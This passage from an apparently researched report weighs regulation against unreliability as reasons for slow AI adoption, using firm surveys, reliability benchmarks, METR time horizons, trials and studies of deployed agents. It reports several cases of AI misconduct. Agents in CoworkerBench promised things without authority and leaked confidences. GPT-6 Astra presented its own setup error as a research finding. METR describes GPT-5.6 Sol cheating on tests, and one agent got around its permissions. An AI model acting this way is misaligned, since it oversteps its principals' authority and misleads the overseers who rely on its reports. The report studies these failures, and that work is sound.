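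Sectors differ in more than their rules. Financial firms work mostly with text and numbers, and they are often larger. In the same period, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer. Financial rules may therefore still limit AI use, even though something other than rules must explain low use in retail. The most likely explanation is that much of a shop's work is moving and selling goods, and a small shop has few documents to process.

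In early 2024 only 1.4% of firms in construction and agriculture used AI to produce goods or services. Yudkowsky had said that the law would stop AIs from building houses, but planning law can't explain why so few firms used AI even for office work. A builder needs no permit to have a model write quotes or chase unpaid invoices.

Counting firms also makes AI look rarer than it is for workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The reasons for not using AI are skewed in the same way, so the national share for "not applicable" mainly reflects the views of small businesses, which are numerous but employ few people each. A law that stopped three very large companies from using AI could affect more workers than a lack of interest among a thousand small ones, yet hardly change the survey results.

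### European firms that considered AI and held back

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks directly about law in its annual survey of computer use in business, which covers about 157,000 enterprises with at least ten workers. Enterprises that have considered AI but don't use it can choose from eight reasons for not using it. In 2025, 70.31% of them chose a lack of relevant expertise, 53.61% unclear legal consequences, 52.72% concerns about data protection and privacy, and 17.79% that AI was not useful to them. These figures come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian chamber of commerce.

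More than half of the firms that had considered AI but not used it said unclear law was a reason. This is the strongest result for the regulation hypothesis in any official survey, but it concerns a small group. The AI Council at BCCI points out that these firms made up only 11.1% of enterprises. Another 20% were using AI. The remaining 69% or so had never considered it, and the survey did not ask them why.

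These numbers put an upper limit on what clearer law could have achieved among the firms that answered. Firms that mentioned unclear legal consequences made up 6.0% of all enterprises, so if all of them had started using AI once the law became clear, the share of enterprises using it would have risen from 20% to 26%. The same calculation for expertise gives 28%. The four answers above add up to 194%, so the average firm gave at least 1.94 reasons. The real effects would therefore have been smaller, since a firm that lacks both legal advice and anyone who understands the technology won't necessarily start using AI when it gets only one of them.

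Eurostat's question can't detect two possible effects of law, so the limit doesn't cover them. Some firms may never have considered AI because they had heard it was legally risky, and firms that already use it may keep it away from valuable tasks for legal reasons.

*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives figures for all eight reasons among larger firms. Each figure is a share of all firms of a given size, including those that use AI.

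| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | 50–249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 10.51% | 10.32% |
| Data protection and privacy | 7.95% | 9.31% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.51% | 8.12% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.51% | 6.94% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.38% | 6.02% |
| Cost | 5.67% | 5.51% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.45% | 3.36% |
| Not useful | 2.09% | 1.55% |

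Law looks more important in large firms when firms that already use AI are excluded. About 55% of large firms and 30% of medium-sized ones used AI, so about 18% of large non-users and 11% of medium-sized non-users mentioned unclear law. Large firms also mentioned privacy and law, taken together, more often than poor data and incompatible systems. This is evidence against the view that integration problems accounted for nearly all of the limits on AI use. Large firms have more legal duties than small ones, but they also have lawyers whose job is to notice those duties, which may make them more likely to mention law.

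Markeviciute takes the low figures for "not useful" as a sign that most companies understand AI could be useful to them. That doesn't follow, because the firms that had never considered AI did not answer the question. If American firms are any guide, many of these firms would have said that AI was irrelevant to their business.

None of the eight reasons mentions errors. A company that tested a chatbot and found that it invented prices would have had to choose "not useful", blame its own lack of expertise, or leave the problem out. The Census lists show an answer about immature technology but none about law. So neither survey can show whether regulation or unreliability matters more.

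The question is a limited measure even of the law's effect, because it is about whether the law is clear rather than whether it prohibits a use. For example, the European Commission confirmed that the AI Act's original duty to ensure that staff understood AI applied even to a company whose employees used ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. Yet the AI Council at BCCI notes that this duty is not on the Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million. A small firm that didn't know this might have avoided a use that the law allowed on mild conditions, and better guidance would have helped it as much as repeal.

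### What European firms feared before ChatGPT

European firms worried about law before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In early 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,640 enterprises for the Commission. The most common obstacles were difficulty hiring people with the right skills (57%), the cost of adopting AI (52%), and the cost of adapting operations (49%). About 33% mentioned liability for damage caused by AI, and 29% mentioned regulatory obstacles.

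Hardly any of this concerned language models. Even a year later, only 1% of European enterprises used AI that generated written or spoken language, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). Companies were complaining about the skills and money needed for image recognition, forecasting and robots. Lack of expertise was still the most common complaint in 2025, even though anyone who could type a question could use a chatbot by then. Firms may now lack a different kind of expertise, such as knowing which tasks to give a model and how to check the results. Or managers may just give this reason whenever a technology is new.

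In October 2026 the Commission published a newer poll, of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies. It covered AI and "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers set tasks, plan shifts or judge performance. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that the top three barriers were high investment costs (50%), unclear law (49%) and lack of expertise (48%). The one-point differences are too small to rank the three.

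The poll's subject probably made law more prominent, because software that monitors workers raises questions of employment and data protection law that a tool for drafting letters does not. Distrust was just as common, since 49% of companies did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. People still took these decisions in 90% of companies. That could reflect legal caution, doubt about the software or a belief that such decisions should be left to managers, and the poll doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

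Half of the companies saw legal uncertainty as a barrier, yet 42% were already using these systems and another 21% planned to. Most of the companies using them described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Legal uncertainty may therefore do more to keep projects small than to prevent them from starting.

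### Large companies that already use AI

Consultancies survey a different group, mostly managers in organisations that have money to spend on AI. In the last edition of Deloitte's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* for 2024, regulatory compliance was the barrier to developing and deploying generative AI that respondents named most often. It was named by 38%, up from 28% at the beginning of the year. The respondents were 2,773 directors and senior executives in 14 countries, all at organisations that already used AI in some form.

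This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. These managers had mostly decided that AI was relevant, had hired people to work on it and were trying to expand its use. More of them blamed regulation than anything else. The increase during 2024 came as companies moved from small trials towards wider use and as the European Union adopted the AI Act. If legal obstacles appear mainly when companies try to expand their use of AI, surveys of non-users will miss them.

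Several things weaken this result somewhat. The answer was about worries over compliance, so it includes companies that feared a rule but had not encountered one. In the previous edition, 36% chose compliance, 30% difficulty managing risks and 29% the lack of a governance model. Some of the risks in the second answer are errors, so managers who worry about errors may divide their answers among several options while those who worry about law choose one. Deloitte also sells advice on risk, governance and compliance, so it benefits when clients regard these as their biggest problems.

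Deloitte's later analysis of the same surveys found that the two concerns were closely connected. Organisations that put most weight on trust and accuracy when choosing a model also prioritised regulatory compliance, governance and risk management. The analysis describes one difficulty in regulated industries, where a company may have to show that it lost no information when it moved its data into a new system. With ordinary tables, it can count the rows before and after. A language-model system cuts documents into overlapping pieces, so comparing the amount of text before and after may not show whether anything was lost. The manager of such a project could truthfully blame regulation, data or the technology.

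McKinsey's 2025 survey *The State of AI* covered problems that AI had caused rather than obstacles to using it. Of its 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, 88% said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among respondents at organisations using AI, 51% had seen it cause at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third had seen harm from inaccuracy, the most common problem.

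Inaccuracy has therefore harmed many companies, though not enough to make them give up AI. It may have limited how widely they used it, as nearly two thirds of respondents said that their organisations had not yet begun to scale AI across the business. McKinsey did not measure how much of that delay came from errors. It also sells help with reorganising companies around AI, so it benefits from a survey showing that nearly everyone uses AI but few use it well.

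Interviews give a better idea of what users mean when they complain about cost. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs’ perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) reports interviews with representatives of 20 small and medium-sized digital companies in 12 EU countries, all already using AI, held between April and July 2026. Subscriptions were usually cheap. The expense came from testing, preparing data, integration, training, security, maintenance and checking the output. One interviewee said, "I can’t see an economic benefit; it’s a cost." Several companies had delayed or avoided hiring, but none reported that AI had made it more profitable.

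The interviewees also worried about data protection and compliance with EU law, partly because they depended on large technology providers. Twenty companies are too few to establish how common these concerns are, but the interviews show that a manager who ticks "cost" may be thinking mainly of verification and integration. The "cost" answers in the official surveys could therefore partly reflect unreliability, just as the "privacy" answers could partly reflect the effect of law.

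### Why the surveys disagree

The results differ less once the people who answered are set beside the answers they gave.

| Survey | Who gave reasons | Most common reason | Share naming law or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 2023–24 | Firms with no plans to use AI | Not applicable, 80.9% | None published for New Hampshire |
| Commission, 2020 | Firms in general | Hiring skilled staff, 57% | 29% |
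| Eurostat, 2025 | Non-users that had considered AI | Lack of expertise, 70% | 54% |
| Commission, 2026 | Small to mid-sized firms, users and non-users | Investment cost, 50% | 49% |
| Deloitte, late 2024 | Executives at organisations using AI | Regulatory compliance, 38% | 38% |

Firms seem to notice obstacles as they reach them. A firm that sees no use for AI has no reason to ask a lawyer about it. Once it wants to use AI, it finds that nobody on the staff knows how, and once it has a working trial, it has to satisfy the legal department. The last row does not have the highest share of respondents naming law, but the surveys offered different answers and probably allowed different numbers of choices, so only the ranking of obstacles within each survey is of much use.

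A common complaint can therefore be a sign of wider AI use, since more firms discover what they lack when more of them try AI. In 2025, medium-sized firms in Denmark and Finland were among the most likely in Europe to mention a lack of expertise, at 15.44% and 13.99%. The same two countries also had the highest rates of AI use, at 42% and 37.8% of all firms, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

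European firms that had considered AI were slightly more likely to cite unclear law as an obstacle in 2025 than in 2024 (53.61% against 52.52%), and the share citing privacy concerns rose by nearly four percentage points. But the share of all firms using AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 8.1%, although part of the increase comes from a slightly broader definition in 2025. These obstacles therefore can't have been decisive for the firms that started using AI in those years.

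"Privacy" is the hardest answer to assign to either explanation. A firm may fear a fine for breaking data protection law, or it may fear that a supplier will leak its customer list, which would worry it even without a law. Eurostat's wording refers to violations of data protection, which suggests a legal concern. The American answer combines privacy with security, and the United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the 22% in North Carolina probably reflects distrust of the technology and its suppliers more than fear of a regulator. Law rivals expertise as the largest obstacle in Europe if all the privacy answers there count as regulation, but expertise is clearly ahead if none do.

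One way around these problems is to test whether firms use AI less where an obstacle is more common, rather than rely on how often firms mention it. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this with Eurostat survey answers for 24 industries in 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. They put the eight reasons into three groups: "mismatch" (missing expertise, poor data, incompatible systems and lack of usefulness), "personal concerns" (law, privacy and ethics) and cost. They compared industries while allowing for lasting differences between countries and between industries.

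Mismatch had the strongest negative link with adoption, and that link grew stronger over time while the links with cost and personal concerns weakened. This is evidence that integration and skills explain low use in Europe better than AI law does, and it is better evidence than a ranking of complaints. It provides little evidence about unreliability, because Eurostat never asked about errors. Cette and colleagues also caution that the direction of causation is uncertain, because using more AI may cause an industry to run short of experts. Their data cover every kind of AI, including robots and image recognition.

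They did find a role for regulation, but mostly for rules unrelated to AI. Firms adopted less AI in industries that relied on energy, transport, telecommunications and business services where regulation limited competition. Adoption was also lower where rules on digital markets were heavy, and where strict rules on hiring and firing applied to industries with high staff turnover. Cette and colleagues suggest that such rules raise the cost of using AI, weaken the pressure to adopt it and make it harder to reorganise staff around it. A manager in one of these industries might not think to mention regulation in a survey about AI. These findings fit any account based on the AI Act less well than they fit Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint about economies so full of rules that new technology could achieve little in them.

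## Tests of reliability and field trials

Tests of the models and trials with people who use them give more direct evidence about unreliability than surveys of firms do. In 2026 the strongest agents could do most of the office work in these tests at least once, but often failed when they had to repeat it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most published test scores are averages, which can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic one both average 60% on 100 tasks. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If the erratic agent tries every task three times, it solves about 94 at least once but only about 22 all three times. A company that has learned which 60 tasks the steady agent can do could stop checking its work on those, but it would have to check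 everything the erratic agent does.

Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k tries. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily pick out a good attempt, such as code with automated tests. Pass^k is more useful for an agent that sends emails or issues refunds, because customers see the first attempt.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced a test of 507 business tasks, which each model attempted 20 times.

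| Model | Solved at least once in 20 runs | Solved every time in 20 runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 12% |

GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the tasks in all 20 runs and 77 in none. On the other three quarters of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of succeeding every time, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra was second on this measure, with 47%, but fifth on average success, with 58%. A buyer who compared averages would therefore have preferred at least three less dependable models to GPT-6 Astra.

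The best choice of model can also depend on how hard it is to check the output. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming test with five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A company with good automated tests would get more out of Opus 5.5, while one that has to trust a single attempt would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

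Some tests of structured work show much less inconsistency among the leading models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) had 19 models carry out 467 long sequences of dependent software calls, five times each. For the leading models, the share of tasks solved every time was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. For the small model GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26.3 points.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts in groups of four, found a gap that varied just as widely. Every model succeeded at least once in nearly every group, but the share of groups in which it succeeded every time was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower. On average, about half of the gap came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs. A company could find these failures in a pilot, but random ones would keep occurring after launch.

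Repeating a task under identical conditions also leaves out the disorder of a real office. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) took tasks that models could do and added hazards to the working environment. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Retrying didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even with four attempts. A firm could remove such failures by waiting for a better model or by tidying its own systems, so this kind of test doesn't show whether they should count as unreliability or as integration cost.

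### Whether reliability rose as fast as accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to track reliability over time. It first appeared in February and was later updated with newer models. The team took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. Two of its members, Kapoor and Narayanan, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that safety slows adoption.

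| Dimension | What it covers | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, steps and cost on repeated runs | Low for all models |
| Robustness | Performance despite faults, changed formats or reworded instructions | Models mostly coped with faults and formats, but rewording still confused many |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Average confidence became more accurate; telling good answers from bad improved on only one of two tests |
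| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Over two years, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA.

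This finding is narrower than it sounds, because the consistency score doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an agent improves from 10% to 90% on every task, its score is 0.64 both before and after, although it has become far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from ability, which is reasonable for an engineer studying erratic behaviour. But a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs it to be both consistent and right.

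They found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, while *APIFlow-Bench* found the opposite. The choice of measure may also explain this difference, since pass^5 gives an agent no credit for failing every time.

### Agents among coworkers

Tests of office work show which mistakes agents still make. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 customer support tasks for a fictional seller of computer parts. The test comes from Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Weaker models used tools wrongly or planned badly. Several middling models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database listed it as one word, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. Stronger models usually got past such problems but missed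 what a person would infer. For example, GPT-5 didn't recognise a refund request as a return, even though the customer's package had already arrived.

Those models date from 2025. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) kept the technical work easy and tested how agents behaved towards other people. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with email, chat, a calendar and files. Other language models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks contain 566 checks, and an agent passes a task only if it passes every check in it.

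OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. It solved 84% of tasks at least once in three runs, 68% on a single run and 50% in all three. In one task, it played a television programming director who had to move a local show. It updated the listings and informed the right departments, but in two of its three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already seen it.

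On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. They passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness. They typically failed by making decisions that belonged to somebody else, promising things without authority or sharing confidential information. Setting the models to reason for longer reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. General capability correlated weakly with keeping confidences (0.30, against 0.87 for all other checks), so more capable models may not fix this weakness unless developers work on it directly.

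The test is also evidence that these errors are not unique to machines. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same working days. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did about as well. The researchers had kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so the comparison was, if anything, unfair to the models. An employer who bars an agent from writing to customers because it fails a third of the time may be holding it to a higher standard than the staff.

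The checking is hard to automate. When five of the models graded runs without the written list of checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning about using one AI system to check another.

### Work that an employer or client would accept

Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its own staff's work by giving them 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models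 it was testing. An editor who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have published that claim.

A month later, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Epoch doesn't need a regulator's approval to publish its charts or articles, so law can hardly explain why its staff still do most of this work.

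Agents have improved quickly at freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though the newer agents also had better supporting software. The test uses 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, and the increase took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent that fails five projects out of six still can't replace a freelancer unless somebody can easily tell which projects it has done well.

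### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gave the main explanation of hallucination. A model learns patterns from its training text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has had only this training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

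The other part explains why later training doesn't stop the guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Developers want high scores, so they end up with models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% confident would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 80% confident would gain 0.2.

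OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

A model that answers more questions correctly may still guess when it should decline. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of its difficult factual questions correctly, more than any rival. But it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, to 88% of the remaining questions, or about 41% of all the questions. These rates apply to hard questions that a model answers from memory, and a company whose chatbot looks up its own price list should see far fewer errors.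 In a 2024 Stanford study, specialist legal research tools that looked up real cases still hallucinated in 17–33% of answers, but those tools are now out of date.

A year after the Gemini result, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he wrote that the remaining weaknesses were "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one user's impression, but it fits the fall in new court cases over invented citations and the mistakes in *CoworkerBench*, which were mostly failures of judgement.

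### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. An agent usually takes less time than a person on the same task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is a better guide to whether an agent can work unsupervised.

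The GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
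| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A company that gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hundred 70-minute tasks and left it alone should expect about 20 failures, and wouldn't know which tasks had failed. An 80% success rate is far too low for many uses. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Ord's assumption of a constant chance of failure per minute, applied to the model's headline 50% horizon of 17 hours, gives about 15 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, but they are far below 17 hours.

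The 80% horizon also grew more than sevenfold in eight months, about as fast as the 50% horizon. This helps explain the finding of Rabanser and colleagues, since an agent can become dependable on short tasks while staying erratic on the longest ones it can manage. As people give it longer tasks, they may keep seeing the same share of failures even though the agent has improved a lot.

Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5's success depended largely on the task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. A company that can tell these groups apart could use the model unattended on some long tasks.

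The longest time horizons are very uncertain because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon and said the test was nearly saturated. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time, which METR currently estimates at about four months, hardly changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than extending it from three minutes to 30.

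Cheating is a more serious problem for unattended use. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and considered neither figure robust. Programming is a good use for AI because automated tests make the work easy to check, but the tests are not a reliable check if a model can pass them without doing the work.

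METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and its researchers found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automated tests scored their work. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on work that a computer can check, but that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

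### Trials with people

The extra work of checking and repairing a model's output shows most clearly when people do real tasks with and without the model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

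The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and fixing its output. A job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and fixing. They also lost time writing instructions and waiting for replies. They knew the code so well that they could often have written a change faster than they could explain it to the model.

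METR began a larger trial later that year and reported the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. The spread of AI had made it hard to run a fair experiment on programmers, because some refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they might have to work without it. The estimates therefore probably understate the benefit.

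Older trials also found that the benefit depended on the task. In three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an early version of GitHub Copilot. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and better on most tasks. But on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer, because they trusted its plausible analysis without checking it.

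Trials can also separate the effect of the product from the effect of the law. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 doctors used one of two ambient scribes or neither. Nabla's scribe cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5%. Microsoft's cut it by 1.7%, too little to distinguish from no effect. Both products operated under the same rules, so regulation can't explain the difference.

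A model's score when tested alone may be a poor guide to how well people do with it. Oxford researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess. Models from 2024 identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. Users left out important details or missed the right suggestion when the model gave it, so a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

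### Whether use grew when reliability improved

None of these error rates shows that errors stopped a deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures in *CoworkerBench* would support the unreliability hypothesis much more strongly if companies had withdrawn similar agents after finding similar failures. If the hypothesis is correct, use should also expand soon after a model becomes dependable enough for a task.

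Epoch originally planned to include a basic chart-making task in its test, but removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, and the law did not change in the meantime. This is only one task, at an organisation that studies AI and so was likely to notice the improvement early.

Coding fits the prediction less neatly. Programmers widely adopted assistants that still made many mistakes, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to a person reviewing the code before it takes effect. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement. On this view, low reliability limits how much people delegate to AI more than how many people use it. METR's 2025 trial complicates this view, because most of the developers kept using the AI code editor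 afterwards although it had slowed them down. They believed that it helped, and adoption depends on what buyers believe about reliability as well as on reliability itself.

Across the economy, use rose much more slowly than reliability in METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose from 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% that winter to 19.8% at the start of May. Adoption would normally lag by a few months, and a firm with no software tasks gains nothing from a model that is better at them. But if unreliability had been keeping large numbers of firms from using AI at all, such a quick improvement should have brought in more of them. The improvement more likely changed what existing users were willing to delegate, which a count of firms can't measure.

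## How working systems are limited, checked and withdrawn

Engineers who built agents for real use in 2025 mostly let them take only a few steps before a person looked at the result, according to *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The study ran from April to November 2025 and drew on 306 survey responses and interviews with the teams behind 20 systems. Its main analysis covers the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Six of the 20 interview cases were also pilots, so some of the agents studied may never have reached ordinary use.

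The agents did fairly ordinary work, such as preparing requests for insurance approval for clinicians, helping sales staff look after customers, and working out why a company's software had failed. Their main purpose was to save time, and 80% of builders named higher productivity as a benefit. About half of the systems served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Interviewed teams said they started with employees because a mistake does less harm inside the company and a colleague can step in.

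### Short runs and human checks

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The builders set these limits themselves. Prototypes and research systems in the survey ran for longer. Teams gave interviewers practical rather than legal reasons for keeping runs short: the tasks were complex, the agents' plans varied unpredictably and long runs were slow.

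Having a person check a model's work after short runs suits small jobs but makes large ones expensive. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a person who checks after ten steps will find a mistake in about one run in ten. After 50 unsupervised steps, about four runs in ten contain a mistake, and the reviewer has five times as much work to search through. But checking a 50-step job every ten steps takes five checks. At $5 each, they would cost $25, which is more than the $20 the model saved in the earlier example.

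In 16 of the 20 cases, the team also fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then looks for risks. It can choose how to do each task, but it can't change the goals. Only one agent, which converts old code to run on newer software, could explore freely. It worked in a sealed-off environment where automated tests checked its changes.

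Other controls limited the harm an error could do. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. Such an agent can diagnose an outage and propose a repair, but an engineer has to make the repair. If the diagnosis is wrong, the engineer may lose a few minutes, whereas an agent with full access could take the whole service down. Three teams ran their agents in test environments, and one put a simplified layer of software between the agent and its real systems. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those permissions when documents and tools had conflicting settings.

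These controls make an unreliable agent usable, but they reduce its value. A team that could trust the agent to repair the outage would also save the engineer's time.

Of the 31 builders who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said people checked the agent's output, and 52% used another language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues describe the builders as relying primarily on human evaluation. But builders could choose several methods, so the answers show how common human checking was, not how much each team depended on it.

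Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Economists recommend this kind of selective checking in theory. It was practical partly because few of the jobs were urgent. Two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams said that an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as a colleague.

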